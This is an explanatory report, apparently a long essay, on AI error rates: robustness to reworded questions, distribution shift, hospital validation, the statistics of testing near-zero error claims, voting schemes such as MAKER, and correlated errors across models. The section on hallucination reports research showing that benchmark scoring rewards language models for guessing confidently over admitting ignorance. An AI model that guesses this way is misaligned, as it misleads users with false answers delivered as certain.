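A conventional test cannot expose a shortcut like this, because developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, and the metal token appears in those scans just as it does in the training scans. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

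Language systems have relied on shortcuts too. In early 2018, two programs scored slightly above people on a well-known reading test. According to Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020), researchers then added one irrelevant but confusing sentence to each passage. The programs' scores fell, while people ignored it and did as well as before.

### Rewording, typing errors and later dates

Those programs are long obsolete. Today's models train on far more varied text, but they still make more errors when somebody alters a question without changing its meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and gave them to models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. In a check of the altered questions, 99.8% still had all the information needed for the answer. The table gives the accuracy lost to the most harmful change of each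 kind, averaged over the six tests.

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, missing minor words, odd spacing | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Extra text, such as an emotional phrase | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Stray spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the question | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |

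These are worst cases within each group, so an ordinary typing error would usually lower the score less. Each question also ran only once in each form, and some answers would have changed on a second run anyway. GPT-5 would probably have done better with more time to reason, but reasoning does not eliminate the problem. When Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, it got more answers right, but the average drop from three harmful changes shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

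AI agents have a similar weakness. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, sensitivity to reworded instructions varied widely from one agent to another.

A change matters more if it alters the problem itself. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that models had some resistance to superficial changes in the answer format, but did significantly worse when changes disrupted the logic of the choices or removed the right one. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), accuracy fell gradually under mild and moderate changes, then dropped sharply at the most severe level. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 98% on unaltered questions to 65% at that level, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 94% to 46%. That level included questions with an impossible premise, and all four models in the study failed almost all of those.

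Time affects a model's performance even when nobody changes the questions. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared language models trained on text from different years. Models predicted text less well the further it was from their training year, and text from after that year was harder to predict than text from before it. The harder case always applies when people use a model, because its training data comes from the past.

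In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained small language models on real requests from one period, place or group of users and tested them on requests from another. A larger model judged each one against an otherwise identical model trained on requests that matched the test. The mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the requests came from a different group of users.

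This means that a company that fine-tunes a small model on data from its current customers should expect worse results with new ones. It is not an error rate, because the answer that lost a comparison may have been acceptable and the judge may have liked it only slightly less.

### AI at outside hospitals

Hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and how common each disease is, so conditions change whenever a new hospital buys a medical AI system. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* gathers six studies from 2022 to 2025 that compared results at the original site with results elsewhere.

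One study tested a commercial system, approved for sale in Europe, that looks for significant prostate cancer in MRI scans. The system found 95% of the cancers at outside hospitals, compared with 96% in the original tests, and correctly cleared 67% of the other patients, compared with 68%. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, fell from 0.95 to 0.91.

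That is a much smaller loss than the 23 points for tumour slides in WILDS. Three of the other studies give these results:

| Task | Measure | Original site | Outside sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling COVID-19 from flu and healthy lungs, chest CT | AUC | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Classifying bone metastases, whole-body CT | Accuracy | 92.3% | 91.1% |
| Finding multiple sclerosis lesions, brain MRI | AUC | 0.95 | 0.933 |

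The chest system's errors changed even though its AUC stayed nearly the same. It caught 83.4% of diseased patients, down from 87.9%, and cleared 91.2% of the others, up from 87.2%. A hospital that relied on the AUC would not have known that the system was missing about a third more cases.

Six studies are a small and probably favourable sample, since developers whose systems fail elsewhere have little reason to publish the results. *From promise to practice*, a review of AI for abdominal scans, found that fewer than 20% of more than 220 validation studies even tested the system on outside data.

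### What broader training can do

The brain MRI system did well at outside sites largely because its developers trained it on artificial scans, made by a second network, as well as real ones. Without the artificial scans, its AUC at outside sites was 0.836 instead of 0.933.

General-purpose models have been trained on far more varied material. On the electricity bills that the older program had failed on, a Gemini model reached 95.24% precision and a Mistral model 91.50%, with layouts unlike those in the examples they received. The comparison is not exact, because the older program was tested on a different unseen layout, but Gemini did better on unfamiliar layouts than the older program did on familiar ones. Gemini's error rate of nearly 5% is still about 16 times the 0.29% that auditors found for typists copying from forms, although reading a bill is harder than copying a form.

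Training on a broad collection of images before learning a particular task also helps. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared this with training from scratch on three of the WILDS tasks. Average scores rose from 50% to 66% for wildlife photographs, from 25% to 48% for satellite images and from 78% to 87% for tumour slides.

A model that loses less accuracy over time is not necessarily more accurate. Holzinger and Colletti trained networks to tell male from female students in American school portraits from 1905 to 2013. The best networks trained only on the portraits were about 93% accurate for the years they had seen and about 79% for later years, as hairstyles, clothing and image quality changed. Networks that had broad training before seeing the portraits lost 8 to 10 points instead of 14, but started out less accurate. A crude network lost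 only 7 points because its accuracy was low to begin with.

Nearly all the models lost only about 3 points when sorting research papers by subject, a task for which broad training had already taught them most of what they needed. Broad training evidently shrinks many gaps, but none of these studies shows it shrinking one enough to support a claim of near-zero error.

### Monitoring and retraining

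If a system's makers cannot prevent a shift, its users can try to detect it. Ben-David and colleagues describe a way to do this without knowing the correct answers. Users label a sample of old inputs "old" and a sample of recent ones "new", then train a second program to tell them apart. If the program does this easily, the inputs have changed, but if it does no better than a coin toss, they probably haven't changed much.

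This would flag the new invoice layout even if the system reads it perfectly, but it would miss the revised coding rule because the records look the same.

Input monitoring could easily miss the storm as well. When rare claims go from 1% to 5% of the total, 96% of the mix is unchanged. Given equal numbers of claims from before and after the change, even the best possible detector could correctly tell which period a claim came from only 52% of the time. By then, the system's error rate has nearly quadrupled. Input monitoring works best for large, visible changes, and somebody still has to check a sample of the answers.

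After finding a shift, developers can retrain the system on recent cases. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one schedule for retraining a program that predicts which loans will go bad. For each year from 2010 to 2018, the program learns from loans made in the previous three years, so the 2015 version uses loans from 2012 to 2014. A real lender would struggle to follow this schedule, because many loans from 2014 would still have years to run in 2015 and the lender wouldn't yet know whether they would be repaid.

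Keeping the old data is sometimes better than discarding it. In an experiment on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues combined many old examples with a few new ones and got better results by weighting the two sets suitably than by using either set alone or treating all examples equally. Whatever the mix, retraining comes after the change, so the system will already have handled some new cases with the old rule. When a change is announced in advance, such as a new statute, users can give a language model the new text along with each question, which should avoid the simplest failures.

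### Handing unfamiliar cases to a person

The remaining option is for the system to process what it recognises and pass the rest to a person. The scanner in the Danish study of hip-replacement questionnaires worked this way and still made a few errors on handwritten numbers.

In the insurance example, suppose the system recognises 80% of rare claims and passes them to a person, who errs on 5% of them. The system handles all the other claims itself and errs on them as often as before.

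| | Quiet season, 1% rare | After the storm, 5% rare |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability without handing over | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Error probability with handing over | 0.18% | 0.5% |
| Claims handed over, per 1,000 | 8 | 40 |

Handing claims to a person cuts the errors after the storm by more than half, but the error probability is still nearly three times as high as in the quiet season. The person also has five times as many claims to review, all of them difficult. An office staffed for the quiet season would soon have a backlog or a hurried reviewer, whose error rate would exceed 5%.

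The arrangement depends on the system recognising when it may be wrong, and the evidence on this is discouraging. The language models that applied repealed law rarely expressed doubt. On GAIA, newer agents were no better overall than older ones at spotting their own wrong answers, and some of the newest were worse, although Rabanser and colleagues did find a general improvement on τ-bench.

A system can also give several possible answers instead of one. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) tested this on tumour slides from new patients and wildlife photographs from new locations. Its method included the right answer more often than the other methods in the comparison. An office could send every case with more than one possible answer to a person. However, a longer list is more likely to contain the right answer simply because it is longer, and it takes more work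 to review.

### Unfamiliar work and people

People also make more errors in unfamiliar conditions, up to 17 times as many in the HEART tables. The Welsh bus driver who took a double-decker under a low bridge was well practised, but in conditions that no longer applied. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, the same weakness that the claims system has in the storm.

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that human errors are easier to manage because they cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and because people often admit when they don't know enough. Language models, it argues, seem to make errors at random and with full confidence.

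AI errors cluster around repealed laws, unseen layouts and impossible premises, so a manager can plan for some of them. But inputs can be unfamiliar to a model in ways people wouldn't expect. Typing errors that a clerk would hardly notice lowered GPT-5's score by up to 9 points. Surface changes affect people too. Schneier and Sanders point out that the wording of an opinion poll can drastically alter the answers. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but that removing those surroundings affects people much less than it affects networks.

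Overconfidence is a particular problem in routine work because the same task recurs. A new clerk who gets an unfamiliar form can ask a colleague, which takes a few minutes. A program that processes the form incorrectly without flagging it may repeat the error on every copy until somebody checks the results.

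## What theory allows and how much testing a near-zero claim needs

Some errors would remain even if conditions never changed, because the input does not always determine the right answer. Suppose a form-reading program reads a smudged digit, and 90% of digits that look exactly like it are 1s and 10% are 7s. The program makes the fewest errors by always answering 1, but it is still wrong 10% of the time. If it answered 7 for a random tenth of these digits, to match the true proportions, it would be wrong 18% of the time.

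### The Bayes error

The lowest error probability that any system can reach on a given kind of input is the Bayes error:

Bayes error = average over all inputs of (1 − probability of the most likely answer)

If one digit in 1,000 has this smudge and the rest are perfectly clear, the Bayes error is 0.1% × 10%, or one in 10,000. At 1,000 digits an hour, neither a person nor a machine can average fewer than one error every ten hours.

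The limit depends on what information the system has. If the smudged digit is the first of a two-digit month, it has to be a 1, and a program that applies this rule makes no error. A phone call to the customer would also settle it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. The question doesn't show which kind the user meant, so the only remedy is to ask.

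Other errors come from limited data or a poor model, and developers can reduce them. A person has only one birthday, but a model cannot work out the date if it is missing from the training data. More data would fix that error, but it would not fix the errors of a model that predicts each word from only the previous two, a common design in the 1980s. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence starting with "He", such a model makes the same prediction for both, because the last two words are "out of" each time. The first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so the model is wrong at least half the time across the two, no matter how much text it was trained on. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this limitation.

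Current designs have had similar weaknesses. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, and when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. Some questions have a definite answer that would take too much computation to find, such as the contents of a well-encrypted message.

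### Why language models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model makes, usually with confidence. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate the probabilities of the text it is given. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. A simple classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Then:

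model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training distribution.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies errors by the model. If it accepts a false statement, the model must assign that statement a probability above 1/E, more than twice the statement's share of the test. If it rejects valid statements, a calibrated model must still assign the rejected group about the right total probability. Each valid statement in that group gets at most 1/E, so most of the remaining probability must go to false statements.

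A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to wrong ones (V/E) is about 0.5%. If the classifier misjudges 10% of birthday statements, a perfectly calibrated model will give a wrong date at least 19.5% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues also show that for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound subtracts a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows, so the guaranteed minimum in this case is about 19% with a billion examples but only about 8% with a million. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample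 to estimate the share not yet seen.

The argument assumes that the training text has no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real text to make more errors. It also assumes that the model is calibrated. This assumption matters more, because it holds well right after pretraining but often fails after later training. The definition of a false statement also matters. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as anything the source documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The 2025 version avoids this by letting the analyst decide what counts as an error.

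A system can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never errs, and because it is badly calibrated, it does not violate the bound.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' continued guessing to the second stage, in which developers refine the model and compare it with others. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that admits ignorance gets nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper covers mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. This shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how much of the guessing the incentive explains.

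They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above t. For the smudged digit, a penalty of nine points makes the expected score for answering 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for leaving it blank. The model does better to answer 1 if the penalty is smaller and to pass the digit on if it is larger.

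### What abstaining costs

Abstaining replaces some errors with unanswered cases, and usually loses some right answers too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple way of abstaining on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The table shows each result before and after this check. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from their reported scores, so they may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

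| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but every model left at least 30% of the questions unanswered. The remaining answers were still wrong 13% to 37% of the time, because a model that makes the same mistake twice passes the check.

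Two smaller models in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) differ even more. On the same set of questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1% and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. But o4-mini also got slightly more right, 24% against 22%, so it would rank higher if only right answers counted. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

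These questions are much harder than copying a form, and a form reader would need to abstain far less often. Somebody still has to handle the cases it passes on. A clerk who looks at the same smudge has the same 10% chance of error as the program, and can do better only by checking another source, such as an earlier form from the same customer.

### Where zero is possible

A program can reach zero error on a task if the rules fully specify the right answer and the program computes it exactly. Adding a column of figures and sorting records by date are tasks of this kind. For some programs, engineers also have a mathematical proof that the output always meets the written specification, so they don't need statistical testing to show that it does.

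A proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is right. Suppose an office means to charge a late fee to customers who take more than 30 days to pay, but someone writes "30 days or more" in the specification. The verified program will wrongly charge everyone who pays on day 30, even though the proof is valid.

Exact computation doesn't correct its inputs either. When a language model reads the amounts on an invoice and a calculator adds them, the addition is correct, but the total is still wrong if the model misreads a 1 as a 7. For reading, and any other step that nobody can fully specify, only trials can support a claim of near-zero error.

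### The rule of three

If a system has error probability p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A tester who sees no errors in n trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error probability is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Claimed upper limit on error probability | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 fields an hour, day and night |
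|---|---|---|
| 0.29%, the pooled rate for single typists | about 1,030 | about an hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | about 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 340 years |

An error-free run of about an hour is therefore enough to show that a program makes fewer errors than a typist on the same forms. Showing that its error rate is near zero takes thousands or millions of times as much testing.

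The system's error rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a fair chance of passing. In a test of 3 million trials, a system that errs once in a million has a 5% chance of making no errors. That chance rises to 22% for a system that errs once in 2 million and 74% for one that errs once in 10 million. A single error does not refute the claim, but it raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million.

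The trials have to be independent and typical of the work. An agent that passed all 100 office tasks in CoworkerBench on all three runs would have 300 clean runs, but only 100 different tasks. That would support an upper limit of about 3% on the error probability for tasks of that kind, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would support.

Somebody also has to mark the results, and at these error rates the marking can easily be less accurate than the system. Faulty answer keys cause the same problem. If people marked 3 million fields with the error rate of single typists, they would get about 8,700 wrong.

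### One failure in a billion hours

The target in aviation is much stricter. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting a claim to meet that target takes 3 billion hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids this problem. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to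 occur, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate.

Butler and Finelli measured how fast programs improve as programmers fix faults, and projected the trend forward. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 98% per input to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

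Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version is wrong once in a million runs and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 93 million hours. But Butler and Finelli calculate that if the errors are not independent, the chance of failure could be as high as about 1% an hour.

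Knight and Leveson ran each of 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and far more versions failed together than would be expected if their failures were independent. The typists in double entry also shared many more errors than would be expected by chance.

Showing that the versions are independent takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. A tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

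Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, avoid having to measure this dependence. They extend an approach by Littlewood and Rushby that pairs a highly reliable channel with a second one simple enough that it may have no faults. The probability that the pair fails is then at most the probability that the first channel fails multiplied by the probability that the second has any fault. If those are one in 10,000 and one in 100, the product is one in a million. But the one in 100 comes from judgement about a design, not from counting failures.

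### 275 million miles

Cars pose the same problem with less extreme numbers. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans die in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, it would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. (Waymo's driverless cars have since covered a comparable distance, but mostly as a service in use, not as a test before release.)

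A test with no deaths needs the fewest miles. If the fleet had the same death rate as human drivers, testers would need to observe 96 deaths to estimate that rate to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer to test because there would be fewer deaths to count.

In a mailing-list reply to the report, the software safety consultant Peter Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He pointed out that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that keep most crashes from killing anyone. Crashes are so much more common than deaths that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each without a crash would be enough. This is a sensible way to get an early answer, and it resembles Swain and Guttmann's advice to take spilled coffee seriously even if it misses the control panel. But it only works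 if driverless cars have the same mix of minor and serious crashes as human drivers. A car that avoided nearly all parking scrapes but occasionally failed to see a truck at full speed would have a high death rate despite its low crash rate.

### Ways to shorten the test

Running many copies in parallel helps more in testing AI systems than in testing the fault-tolerant systems Butler and Finelli wrote about. They noted that the equipment for testing those systems is too expensive to use more than about ten at once. An office program can run on thousands of servers and process 3 million forms in an afternoon. The main difficulty is then getting 3 million different real forms and their correct answers. Testing a thousand copies on the same form adds almost no information if they all read it the same way.

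Testing faster than real time works best for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, a system that takes ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing to show one expected failure at their target rate. A system that takes one input a month would need 16 days. Payroll runs and monthly reports are closer to the second system, so faster testing could work for them if someone can check the answers quickly enough.

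Simulated test cases cost less than real ones. According to the engineering site GlobalSpec, Kalra and Paddock suggest supplementing road testing with simulators, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies. But a simulator contains only the situations its makers thought to include. If it omits one in every 100,000 real cases, and the system fails all of those, the system could complete a billion simulated runs without error and still fail one in 100,000 real cases.

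Testers can also count earlier evidence, such as a record of good work by the same developers. Littlewood and Strigini examined this in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. If someone has no particular view of a program's failure rate beforehand, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance of another s clean hours is:

t ÷ (t + s)

A program that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion hours without one.

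Starting with more confidence that a system is perfect gives a better answer, but most of the final confidence then comes from that starting assumption. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a program is perfect, and thinks that if it isn't, it errs once in 1,000 cases. After 10,000 clean trials, the 1% doubt shrinks to about one in 2 million. If the engineer instead thinks that an imperfect program would err once in a million cases, the same trials reduce the doubt only from 1% to 0.99%. A proof might justify being 99% sure of a short verified program before testing, but it is hard to see what could justify that confidence in a large language model.

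Tests aimed at rare failures are probably the most useful of these methods. Suppose 1% of forms are handwritten, and testers want handwriting to add no more than one error per million forms overall. The error probability on handwritten forms then has to be below one in 10,000, and showing this takes 30,000 handwritten forms processed without an error. An ordinary sample would need about 3 million forms to include that many. The other 99% of forms still need their own evidence, and testers can't target a kind of form they haven't thought of.

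Adversarial tests, in which people look for inputs that break the system, are good at finding faults for the same reason. But an adversarial test that finds no faults cannot support a bound like 3/n, because the testers did not draw their cases in the proportions that occur in use.

### After an update

Error-free trials support a claim only about the version tested. If a supplier updates its model every month and the system reads 1,000 fields an hour around the clock, each version will handle about 720,000 fields. Even if a version made no errors in that time, the office could claim only that its error probability is at most one in 240,000. To support a claim of one in a million, the office would need about four months without an update.

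With an ordinary program, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one function, so the earlier evidence for the rest still holds. Retraining a neural network, however, can change its answer to any input. Running the new version on the old test forms takes little effort and is worth doing. But if developers have used those forms to find and correct errors, a run without errors is only weak evidence of how the system will handle forms it has not seen. The same problem arises when a tester finds an error, has it fixed and wants to count the earlier trials.

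A distribution shift weakens the evidence even if the system stays the same. Suppose a program has passed 3 million clean trials, and then a supplier introduces a new form that makes up one case in 1,000. None of the trials included the new form, so the program might get every such case wrong. The upper bound on its error probability therefore rises from one in a million to about one in 1,000. About 3,000 clean trials on the new form would bring the bound on that form's contribution back below one in a million, provided that somebody notices the change.

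## Claims of zero error and the methods behind them

Researchers and companies claim zero or near-zero error, sometimes with far less testing than such a claim needs. In the best-documented example, a language model solved a puzzle in more than a million steps. The published method is detailed enough to show what the result depends on.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a set of disks. The disks start on one peg, stacked from the largest at the bottom to the smallest at the top. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier attempts, language models that tried to write out the whole solution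 could usually manage five or six disks, but almost always failed with more.

The system, MAKER, calls the model separately for each move. Each call contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model replies with one move and the resulting position, and a program passes both to the next call. No call includes a long history, which probably helps, since Zhao found that a small model made fewer errors on the second half of a long calculation when it received that half as a separate task.

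MAKER asks for each move several times and treats the answers as votes. An answer wins when it leads every other answer by a set margin, which was three votes in the full run. In that run, the system went on to the next move if the first three answers agreed, and otherwise kept asking until an answer won.

The system also discards any answer that breaks the required format or runs past 750 tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. Both faults often accompany errors in reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

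Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for a vote. With a margin of k, the chance that the right answer wins a step is:

chance of a correct step = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

The chance of getting all the steps right is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. At an error probability of one in 1,000 per step, a run without voting would contain about 1,050 errors. With a margin of three votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the whole puzzle has about a 99.9% chance of having no errors. At one error in 100, the same margin gives only a 34% chance, but a margin of four raises it to 99%.

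Longer tasks need only slightly more voting. If each answer has a one in 1,000 chance of error, a task a thousand times as long needs a winning margin one vote larger.

MAKER solved the puzzle without an error, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. By the rule of three, a million steps without an error put the error probability after voting below about one in 350,000 for steps like these. A system at that limit would complete the puzzle without an error only one time in 20, so one perfect run does not show that the next would be perfect. The formula gives much better odds, but it assumes that errors on the same step are independent.

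The model's errors on repeated attempts at the same step were not quite independent. In an early test by Meyerson and colleagues on 10,000 random steps, the model got no step wrong in both of two runs. In the full run, they expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two steps. They found many more such steps when they accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and fewer when they discarded those answers.

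One move took 18 votes to decide. The top disk on one peg was disk 2, but some answers put disk 13 on that peg as if disk 14 were on top. These answers recorded the new position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes, and the right answer eventually won.

Voting only helps if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose the model finds the right move in some position only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same wrong move. Requiring a winning margin of three votes then selects the right move 23% of the time, and raising the margin to ten lowers that to 2%. One such step among a million would ruin the run.

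The result also depends on knowing the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. Each step had exactly one right answer, so a program could count matching votes. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. They aimed to show that many unreliable calls to a model can be combined into a reliable process, and they succeeded for this kind of task.

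A clerk who handles a complaint has to decide what the steps are, and two good replies to the customer will not match word for word. A vote might never end if it required exact matches. If it accepted similar replies, something would have to judge whether they were similar enough, and that judgment could also be wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues have begun to relax the first requirement. In a more general version, copies of the model propose ways to split a problem and vote on them. This version got every multiplication of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But a pocket calculator is more accurate, and multiplication, too, has a single right answer.

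### How far voting can reduce errors

A simpler scheme runs a fixed number of copies and takes the majority answer. With five copies, the majority is wrong when at least three of them are wrong. If each errs 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of this is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

There are ten ways to choose three wrong copies out of five, and five ways to choose four. The formula assumes that all the wrong copies give the same answer, so the true rate is lower if their answers differ.

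Now suppose that every copy gets the same 0.5% of cases wrong, such as a smudged 1 that they all read as a 7. Each copy still errs 5% of the time overall, and their errors are independent on all other cases.

| Copies voting | Error if all errors are independent | Error if 0.5% of cases defeat every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.09% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.59% |
| 9 | 0.0033% | 0.502% |
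| 13 | 0.0001% | 0.500% |

At 1,000 cases an hour, 13 fully independent copies would make about one error every 1,000 hours. With the shared failures, they would make five errors an hour, and adding a thousand more copies would not change that. The office would also get no warning of these errors, because the copies would all agree.

### Programs and models that fail together

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment showed that separately written programs can also fail on the same inputs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, and some students had mishandled the same difficult special cases.

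Copies of a single language model have much more in common than those programs did, because they have the same training and internal settings. Only the random choice of words differs from one run to the next. Models from different companies should be more independent, but they also share many errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, covering 71 models and questions with three wrong options, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another set, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

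Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. The pattern of agreement is a bigger problem for voting. Models from the same company shared more errors, as one might expect, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. An office that builds a panel from each supplier's best model would therefore be choosing models that tend to make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those.

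Shared errors also distort the results when one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same error. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

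*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Its actual share ranged from about that level to 100%, so on some questions every model chose the same wrong answer.

Newer models have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so neither a vote among the models nor a program that picks one model for each problem could have scored above 94.8%.

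Seventeen is a small number, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may come from faults in the answer key or the marking. Chen had to replace an earlier marking program that had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. But the pattern recurred on other tasks. All the models failed the same 7.9% of a set of coding problems, and the same 12.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions asked without answer options.

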